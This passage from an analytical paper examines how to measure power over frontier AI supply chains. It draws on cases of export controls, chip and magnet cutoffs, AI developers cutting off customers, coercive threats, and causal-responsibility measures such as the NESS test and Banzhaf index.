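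Photoresist was much harder to replace, but Japan approved its first shipment within about five weeks, and Samsung bought more from a Japanese-owned plant in Belgium. Japan still supplied about 77 percent of South Korea's photoresist imports in 2022. Because supply continued, Japan's power over photoresist went largely untested. The dispute shows only that licensing can frighten buyers into diversifying even when they can still get the material. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023.

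China responded to American tariffs in April 2025 by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped a plant in Chicago for a week, and several European parts makers shut production lines. Magnets are a small share of a carmaker's spending, so measuring that share would not have predicted the damage.

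Exports recovered over the summer, mainly because the two governments reached a truce in which the United States lifted restrictions it had just placed on chip-design software. New suppliers had hardly begun to produce. This case comes closest to confirming the simple test for a chokepoint: a share near 90 percent, no quick substitute, and losses to buyers that are large compared with the seller's lost revenue.

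A 90 percent threshold would have missed Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech. It makes diodes and transistors that often cost a few cents each. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block the company's decisions, saying Wingtech might move technology and production out of Europe. China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages about 70 percent of the company's chips.

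Other companies make similar parts, so σ should be high after a year or two. In the first weeks it was close to zero, because carmakers kept little stock and had to test and approve replacement parts before using them. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico and estimated the cost of the shortage at about 150 billion yen, roughly half of Nexperia's annual sales. China began allowing exports for civilian use in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month.

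The two halves of Nexperia remained in dispute. The European side had stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan, and neither side could supply finished chips at the old rate without the other. The company's central role in car production was clear only to someone who knew where it packaged its chips and how long carmakers take to approve a substitute.

### When developers and cloud companies cut off customers

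AI developers have cut off customers several times, usually after a change of owner or because the customer was a competitor. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a coding tool, less than five days' notice before sharply reducing its access to Anthropic's models, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf promoted Google's Gemini and let customers use their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored full access.

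Anthropic went further that September by refusing to serve companies with majority owners in China and some other countries, wherever those companies operated. An executive told the Financial Times that this could cost Anthropic sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Chinese developer Zhipu almost immediately offered to move affected customers to its own models, as Chinese companies had done when OpenAI blocked access from China in 2024. The ban did not block all access. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers.

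OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end access for Cursor, another coding tool, because SpaceX had bought it. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed a cutoff date of 12 November, which gave Cursor 76 days to prepare.

A tool like Cursor or Windsurf can send requests to a different model within hours, so the simple test based on share, notice and replacement time predicts almost no loss of service. The company instead loses users who prefer the missing model. Measuring a developer's power over such a company therefore requires knowing how many users would leave to keep using the model. None of these cutoffs has visibly changed what frontier developers can build.

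No frontier developer appears to have lost its cloud provider against its will, so the evidence comes from other customers. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021 with about a day's notice, and Parler was offline for roughly five weeks. The test gives almost exactly the same loss for a share of 100 percent and a replacement time of five weeks. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after new EU sanctions. Nayara went to court and hired an Indian email provider, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later.

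In September 2025 Microsoft ended some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the Guardian reported that the military was using them for mass surveillance. The Guardian also reported that the unit had quickly moved its data out of Microsoft's cloud, but storage and ordinary servers are much easier to find than tens of thousands of connected AI chips. These cases show how fast a cloud company can cut off access, but they are weak evidence of how long a frontier developer would take to recover.

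### Threats that nobody had to carry out

These cases are a biased sample because they include only cutoffs that took place. Drezner (2003) argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a country threatened with sanctions will give in before they are imposed if conceding would hurt it less than the sanctions would. Most successful coercion should therefore end at the threat stage, and the sanctions researchers observe should mostly be cases where the threat failed.

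Suppose a supplier threatens to cut off ten buyers unless each makes a concession that would cost it $10 million. Six would lose $50 million each if cut off, so they give in. The other four would lose only $5 million each, so they refuse and the supplier cuts them off. An analyst who studied only the four cutoffs would put the supplier's power at $5 million per buyer, when the true average across all ten is $32 million.

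ASML may have been in the same position as the six. The United States could not order a Dutch company to stop selling to China, so it reportedly threatened to apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims control over foreign goods made with American technology. Maggiori (2026), in *Geoeconomics*, cites this case as an example of a company that complies because refusing would cost it more. If ASML would lose 10 by giving up the Chinese sales in question and 40 under the American rule, it gives up the sales. The public then sees only the loss of 10, and the 40 that explains the decision doesn't appear in any trade data because the penalty was never imposed.

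The same problem affects estimates of China's power. In October 2025 China announced much wider rare-earth controls, including special scrutiny of exports used to make advanced chips, but it suspended them in November, before most had taken effect. In return, the United States suspended a rule that extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. A count of actual cutoffs would give China's rare-earth controls almost no weight.

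According to a January commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), the Trump administration held back from new export controls or sanctions in response to Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. If so, China's hold over rare earths was influencing American policy without a new threat.

This selection problem is smaller for the AI chip controls. The United States wanted to deny China the chips, and no realistic concession would have satisfied it. The chip controls may therefore be a fairer test of what a cutoff does than most sanctions.

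### Looking for threats in company texts

Threats show up in what companies tell their investors. *Chokepoints* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2025) uses large language models to look for them, including threats that secured compliance without formal action. Its main sources are analysts' reports on companies and transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results and answer questions.

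*Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to pick out documents that mention tariffs, sanctions, export controls or similar measures. The model then answers about 55 questions on each document, using a second, longer prompt. The questions cover who imposed the measure, who it targeted, which product it affected, whether it was in force or only threatened, and how the company responded. For ASML, the model flagged 25 earnings calls between 2021 and early 2025. It correctly identified the United States and the Netherlands as the countries imposing controls and China as the target, and it recorded lower sales in China.

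In *Geoeconomic Pressure*, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2026) extend the work to about 1.22 million documents. They count a response only if the company itself says the measure caused it. If a firm mentions tariffs and separately announces a new factory, they don't count the factory as a response to the tariffs.

The United States imposed 63 percent of the export controls they found, and China was the target of 64 percent. The semiconductor supply chain accounted for 45 percent of the products involved. Companies in the targeted country were 24 percentage points more likely than other affected companies to say they were increasing research and development, and nearly all of that difference came from Chinese companies. This fits Liu and colleagues' findings, although Chinese executives have good reason to tell investors and the government that their companies are developing their own technology.

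They also tested whether the United States restricts the products whose loss would hurt China most. They used trade data from 2018, before most of the controls, to calculate how much China would lose if each American industry withdrew. Companies in the top 1 percent of industries by this measure were nearly 2.8 times as likely as those in a typical industry to report export controls or sanctions on China. The measure explains only a little of the variation between companies, and it leaves out indirect links such as American technology that reaches China through Taiwanese chips.

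The method is better at describing measures in force than at finding successful threats. In an April 2025 version, Clayton and colleagues found that companies generally responded more strongly to current measures than to possible future ones, and often said only that they were monitoring the possible ones. By June, they had removed from the paper's abstract the promise to quantify threats that work without formal action. A company that gives in to a threat may also prefer not to tell its investors.

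The method misses even some open measures. Of 100 Chinese companies on US control lists, only a quarter ever mentioned export controls as affecting them. The share was about 7 percent among other Chinese companies, which suggests that the model is detecting something real.

Manela (2025), in *Geoeconomic Pressure*, a critique of the study, points out that a model trained on recent text may read later events, such as the use of rare earths as a weapon, into older documents. He asks whether this hindsight is why Brexit, which threatened tariffs between Britain and the EU, doesn't show up in the graphs. He also suspects that the focus on the United States and China partly reflects whose companies are in the sample. Human readers would have the same hindsight problem, since they also know what happened. Manela suggests using models trained only on text from before each document's date.

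The choice of documents may be a bigger obstacle for frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the years the study covers, so they held no public earnings calls. If a cloud company had got its way by threatening to withhold chips from either of them, the method could have detected the threat only if the cloud company's executives or an analyst had mentioned it.

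## Cases in which the tests name the wrong actor

Even with exact figures for every supplier, a test can name an actor that can't change the outcome (a false positive) or miss one that can (a false negative). This happens when several suppliers could each do the same job, when a supplier would lose too much by carrying out its threat, when someone other than the firm makes the decision, or when a firm gets what it wants by luck.

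### When one of two suppliers would be enough

Saying that a firm has power over an outcome is close to saying that it could cause that outcome. In *Social Power and Social Causation*, Braham (2008) lists thinkers from Thomas Hobbes to Dahl and Riker who noticed this similarity. Lawyers and philosophers who study causation have therefore already encountered the removal test's main weakness.

Lawyers call their version the but-for test, under which a defendant's action caused a harm if the victim would not have suffered it without that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. Courts depart from it when two people each do enough to cause the harm. If two people separately light fires, and either fire alone would have burned down the house, neither fire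 made a difference by this test, but courts hold both people liable.

*Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees 2009) describes three walkers who find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk. Any two of them could lift the trunk, but all three do. By the but-for test, none of them helped cause the rescue, because the other two could have managed alone.

Braham and van Hees prefer the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. An action counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that were together enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without that action. The actions of any two walkers form such a set, so all three walkers helped to cause the rescue.

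In the six-firm example, all six firms take part, but the foundry, one designer and one developer would be enough for the run. Each firm is a necessary member of at least one such trio, so the NESS test counts all six as causes. The NESS test corrects the removal test's score of zero for the designers and developers, but unlike the removal test, it doesn't distinguish them from the foundry.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add degrees. An actor's degree of responsibility is

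1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that actor. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters scores 1.

| | Foundry | Each designer | Each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
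| Other firms that must drop out first (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Sufficient sets in which the firm is necessary | 21 | 7 | 3 |
| Sufficient sets with no unnecessary member | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Braham and van Hees measure an actor's overall contribution by counting the sets in which it was necessary, as in the third row. These counts equal the firms' swings, and the measure they prefer is a generalised Banzhaf index. A stricter form of the NESS test allows only sets in which every member is necessary, and counting those gives the same ratios here as the degree of responsibility. The foundry contributes seven times as much as a developer by the first count and three times as much by the second, so the choice of method changes the size of the gap but not the ranking.

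Chip exports to China show how the but-for test can fail in practice. Since Nvidia stopped shipping H200s in November 2026, newly made ones have been kept out of mainland China by both Nvidia's decision and Beijing's refusal to admit most of those already in Hong Kong. If Nvidia alone reversed its decision, the new chips would probably be held up in Hong Kong with the others. If Beijing alone reversed its decision, the chips in Hong Kong would get in, but Nvidia would still not ship new ones. By the but-for test, then, neither decision is keeping new chips out, though each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The law is little help, because courts mostly hold neither party liable when each merely failed to act and either failure would have been enough to cause the harm.

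The degree of responsibility also has problems. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) gives an example about blocks of votes that also applies to compute. Suppose a run needs 6 units, and one cloud company contributes 8 and another 3. If the larger company must contribute everything or nothing, the smaller one never makes a difference and scores 0. If the larger company can contribute part of its compute, it might offer only 4 units, in which case the run would depend on the smaller company, which therefore scores 1/2. The smaller company would still score 1/2 if the run needed 501 units, the larger company contributed 1,000, and the smaller one contributed 1.

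As one fix, Halpern suggests counting how many of the larger company's possible changes would make the smaller one decisive. In the first example, three of the larger company's eight possible changes would do this (cutting its contribution to 3, 4 or 5 units), so the smaller company scores 3/8.

Analysts are often unsure whether a substitute would work. Chockler and Halpern deal with this by taking the expected degree of responsibility, which they call the degree of blame. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the second designer's chips can't handle the run. The first designer's degree of blame is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.8.

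When actors are redundant, the removal test gives false negatives. The number k helps to correct them because it gives the size of the group to test. For a designer with k = 1, the analyst removes both designers together, and for a developer with k = 2, all three developers. The analyst then has to ask what could make the whole group withdraw at the same time. For memory makers, an order from the South Korean government could. If nothing plausible could make the group withdraw, a score of 1/2 or 1/3 is itself a false positive. Halpern points out that these scores don't behave like probabilities, so a developer that scores 1/3 does not have a one-in-three chance of stopping anything.

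### When a supplier can't afford to carry out its threat

ASML has no competitor in EUV machines, so it is certainly pivotal for the growth of chip production. But it may not be the most powerful company in the supply chain, because being pivotal doesn't mean it can get what it wants by threatening to stop selling.

A threat is credible if the actor would still want to carry it out after the other side refused. Suppose a supplier earns $100 million a quarter from a customer and threatens to withhold its product unless the customer makes a concession. If the customer refuses, the supplier can sell as usual or withhold the product and earn nothing. If the two will never deal with each other after this quarter, withholding gains the supplier nothing, so it sells. A customer that foresees this can ignore the threat, even if losing the product would ruin its business.

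Repeated dealings can make the threat credible, because the supplier may accept a loss now so that customers believe it later. Let c be what one quarter's cutoff costs the supplier, g what it gains in every later quarter from customers giving in, and l what it loses in every later quarter because some customers have moved to rivals. If a dollar next quarter is worth δ dollars today, the supplier gains from carrying out the threat when

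c < δ(g − l) / (1 − δ)

Suppose c is $100 million, g is $10 million and δ is 0.95. If no customers leave, the right-hand side is $190 million, which exceeds c, so the threat is credible. If departing customers cost the supplier $6 million a quarter (l), the right-hand side falls to $76 million and the threat is not credible. Once l exceeds g, the threat isn't worth carrying out, however patient the supplier is. Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride lost business in this way and never recovered most of their South Korean sales, although their government, not the companies, decided on the restrictions.

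For ASML, l is probably small for years, since customers have no rival to move to. The difficulty is c, because only a handful of chipmakers buy EUV machines, and ASML could not easily replace TSMC's orders if it refused to supply it. ASML would also lose revenue at once, while TSMC would keep making chips on the machines it already owned.

Refusing to service installed machines would hurt a chipmaker much sooner, but it could also cost ASML far more than the service fees. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) discusses a US bill that would end servicing in China and limit sales of new machines. It reports that ASML's lost service revenue is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but that as much as $9 billion of sales to China could be at risk. The limits on new machines account for part of that gap. But a chipmaker would also hesitate to buy an expensive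 machine from a company that might stop maintaining it, so ASML could lose new sales even if it chose to end servicing itself.

Smaller threats cost TSMC less to carry out. It already turns down some requests for chips from Nvidia and Broadcom, and while its factories are full, it can sell the same capacity to somebody else. If one customer pays $100 million and the next would pay $98 million, refusing the first costs TSMC only $2 million. TSMC can therefore credibly threaten to move a designer back in the queue, but not to stop making AI chips altogether, because other customers could not replace that much revenue. A threat against Nvidia is somewhere in between, since Nvidia takes more than half of the packaging capacity and other designers could not use all of it immediately.

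TSMC's position also depends on the shortage. If it had idle factories, it could not resell the capacity of a customer it refused, and c would rise towards the full $100 million. If TSMC often used its position to extract concessions, designers would have more reason to pay Intel or Samsung to expand, which would raise l.

Treating every sole supplier as a strong bargainer produces false positives. To avoid them, an analyst can record two figures for each supplier: the loss to others if it withdraws and the loss to itself. Only the first matters when an earthquake, a bankruptcy or a government order interrupts supply. Both matter when the supplier threatens to withhold it. The analyst should calculate both figures separately for refusing one customer, delaying deliveries and stopping altogether, because a supplier that would lose too much from a full cutoff may still gain by delivering a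 month late.

### When somebody else makes the decision

A government order can make a cutoff credible even if the firm would never choose it. In 2019, under heavy pressure from the United States, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute. ASML had the machine and wanted to sell it. If we test only for who makes the product, we wrongly identify ASML as the pivotal actor (a false positive) and miss both governments (false negatives).

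*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states come to hold this kind of power. Many economic networks grow unevenly, so most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can use the hub against others if its own institutions and norms allow it to. It can then deny an adversary access (the "chokepoint effect") or collect information from the traffic (the "panopticon effect").

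Tests based on withdrawal miss the panopticon effect, the power an actor gains by observing what others do. Suppose a government ordered cloud companies to report every customer that rents more than 10,000 AI chips. Nobody would lose any compute, so a withdrawal test would show no loss. But the government would learn who was preparing a large training run and could use that knowledge to enforce a pause.

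The dispute over ASML's older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines shows how legal authority can shift while the technology stays the same. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of these machines between 2024 and early 2026, and SMIC uses DUV machines to make Huawei's AI chips. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain", by which it means controllable by governments.

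The MATCH Act, which FDD Action supports, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other toolmaking countries 150 days to match American restrictions. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department could claim jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain American technology. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. According to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners.

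A sale now needs ASML's agreement and, for restricted machines, a Dutch licence. The bill would make the US government another actor that could block a sale on its own. China is trying to influence the same decision in the opposite direction. IO+ reports that it adopted decrees in 2026 threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If the bill passed, ASML could be unable to obey either country without breaking the other's rules.

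The United States can put pressure on ASML or on the Dutch government, and ASML may be the easier target because it counts mainly its own losses. Suppose that giving up its Chinese sales would cost ASML 10 and that Chinese retaliation would cost other Dutch companies 15. ASML would give in to a threat that would cost it 20, but the Dutch government, which counts the full 25, would refuse if the threatened loss to the whole country was also 20. However, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, point out that a government that gives in can also make domestic firms comply, even those over which the United States has little direct power. The MATCH Act would put pressure on governments first and then on firms.

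Authority over a hub isn't enough if domestic politics prevent a government from using it. In *The Political Economy of Geoeconomic Power*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) treat a government's power abroad as partly dependent on domestic politics. Critics in the Netherlands point out that American companies keep winning exemptions from controls that the US government justifies on national security grounds.

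The same problem of finding out who decides arises with developers. The table lists who can overrule management at four developers, under arrangements they had disclosed before the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's rules in particular could change because of its share sale.

| Developer | Who can overrule management | Source of the power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its board, and behind it the non-profit OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation appoints and can remove the directors |
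| Anthropic | Its board, and behind it the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Trust's special shares let it elect a majority of directors |
| Meta | Nobody, if Mark Zuckerberg disagrees | His shares carry about 61 percent of the votes |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk, through its parent SpaceX | His shares carry a large majority of SpaceX's votes |

Share ownership would be a misleading guide to who holds power at most of these companies. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent. A ranking by shares would put Microsoft slightly ahead, but only the Foundation can choose the board, and its safety committee can halt a model's release. At Anthropic, Google and Amazon own large stakes that mostly carry no votes, while the trust that can elect most of the board is run by trustees with no financial stake. However, under rules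 Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

Zuckerberg owns only about an eighth of Meta, but in any simple-majority vote his Banzhaf index is 1 and every other shareholder's is 0. An analyst studying whether Meta will join a pause can therefore treat the company and Zuckerberg as one actor. SpaceXAI is less independent than its compute suggests, because SpaceX can decide how to use that compute, as it did when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

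Tests based on formal rights can also identify actors who lack power in practice. OpenAI's board had the formal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but it could not uphold the decision once most of the staff threatened to leave. The power of trusts and foundations that have never overruled management on a major decision remains largely untested.

For each act, such as withholding a machine or stopping a training run, an analyst can correct for these errors by asking who can order it, who can block it, and who can replace the person deciding. The answers may differ between supplying something and withholding it. The Dutch government can stop ASML from selling a machine to China by refusing a licence, but issuing one doesn't oblige ASML to sell. Owners and governments count as separate actors only if they might disagree with the firm, since counting them in every case would overstate how many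 actors have a veto.

### When luck looks like power

The political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished between getting what one wants and being able to secure it. As Lukes and Haglund report, he defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much that probability rises if you try. Therefore

chance of success when trying = luck + decisiveness

In Dahl's notation, p₂ is luck and M is decisiveness. Barry thought an actor had more power if it was decisive against a wider range of opposition. If Mexico's interests happen to match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

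The US government has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. Nvidia may control American export policy, or the government may have had its own reasons to allow the sales, such as raising revenue or keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips. In the second case, Nvidia might have got its way without asking, so the sales alone don't show that it controls the policy. The table uses invented probabilities to separate the two explanations.

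| Government's own view of the sales | Chance of approval without lobbying (luck) | Chance with lobbying | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Opposed | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

An analyst who observed only the first government would see the firm succeed 95 percent of the time, although lobbying raised its success rate by only 5 percentage points. The firm's average decisiveness across the three governments, 0.10, is a better rough guide to its power.

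Nvidia's record suggests a good deal of luck and some power. The United States tightened its export controls three times between 2022 and 2025, each time against the company's wishes. It reversed course in the summer of 2025 after Jensen Huang had argued publicly for selling to China, so lobbying may have helped while the government was undecided. But Nvidia could not get China to let the chips in after the United States had approved them.

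Some actors repeatedly get what they want because of their position. Keith Dowding calls this systematic luck and defends the idea against Barry's criticisms in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (2003). Chinese chipmakers may be an example. American controls and Beijing's import limits have together given them most of their home market, whether or not they asked for either policy. Dowding distinguishes power from luck by whether an actor can respond when somebody challenges its interests, which only a powerful actor can do. If Beijing decided to admit every H200 on offer, Chinese chipmakers would probably lose many orders and could do little about it.

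Lukes and Haglund object that calling such a pattern luck can hide power. Businesses constrain politicians just by doing their ordinary work, because a government that harms them may lose votes at the next election. A firm may never need to lobby if officials already know what they would lose by harming it. Beijing might protect SMIC partly because its plans for domestic AI chips would fail without SMIC's factories. In that case SMIC has power over the policy even if its managers never mention it, and treating its success as luck would be a false negative.

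Counting a firm's successes can easily credit it with power it lacks, and looking only for deliberate pressure can easily miss power the firm does have. It helps to look for occasions when the government wanted something the firm opposed, and then ask what the firm could withhold from it. The Banzhaf index largely avoids the problem by ignoring preferences, though Garrett and Tsebelis considered that omission its main fault.

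### Errors by test

The table shows the error to expect from each test in each situation. The threat test is whether an actor could win a concession by threatening to withdraw. "Both" means that the test names the firm holding the asset and misses whoever can overrule that firm.

| Test | Several suppliers could do the job | Threat too costly to carry out | Somebody else decides | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
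| Share of compute | False positive | False positive | Both | Little effect |
| Removal of one actor | False negative | False positive | Both | False positive if the baseline is wrong |
| Residual supply index | False negative | False positive | Both | Little effect |
| Fishman's conditions for a chokepoint | False negative | Mostly avoids the error | Names countries, but can miss a foreign government's influence | Little effect |
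| Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices | False positive if the others rarely drop out | False positive | Both | Little effect |
| NESS test and degree of responsibility | False positive if the others can't plausibly drop out | False positive | Both | False positive if needless lobbying counts as a cause |
| Expert ratings and counts of successes | Either | False positive | Both | False positive |
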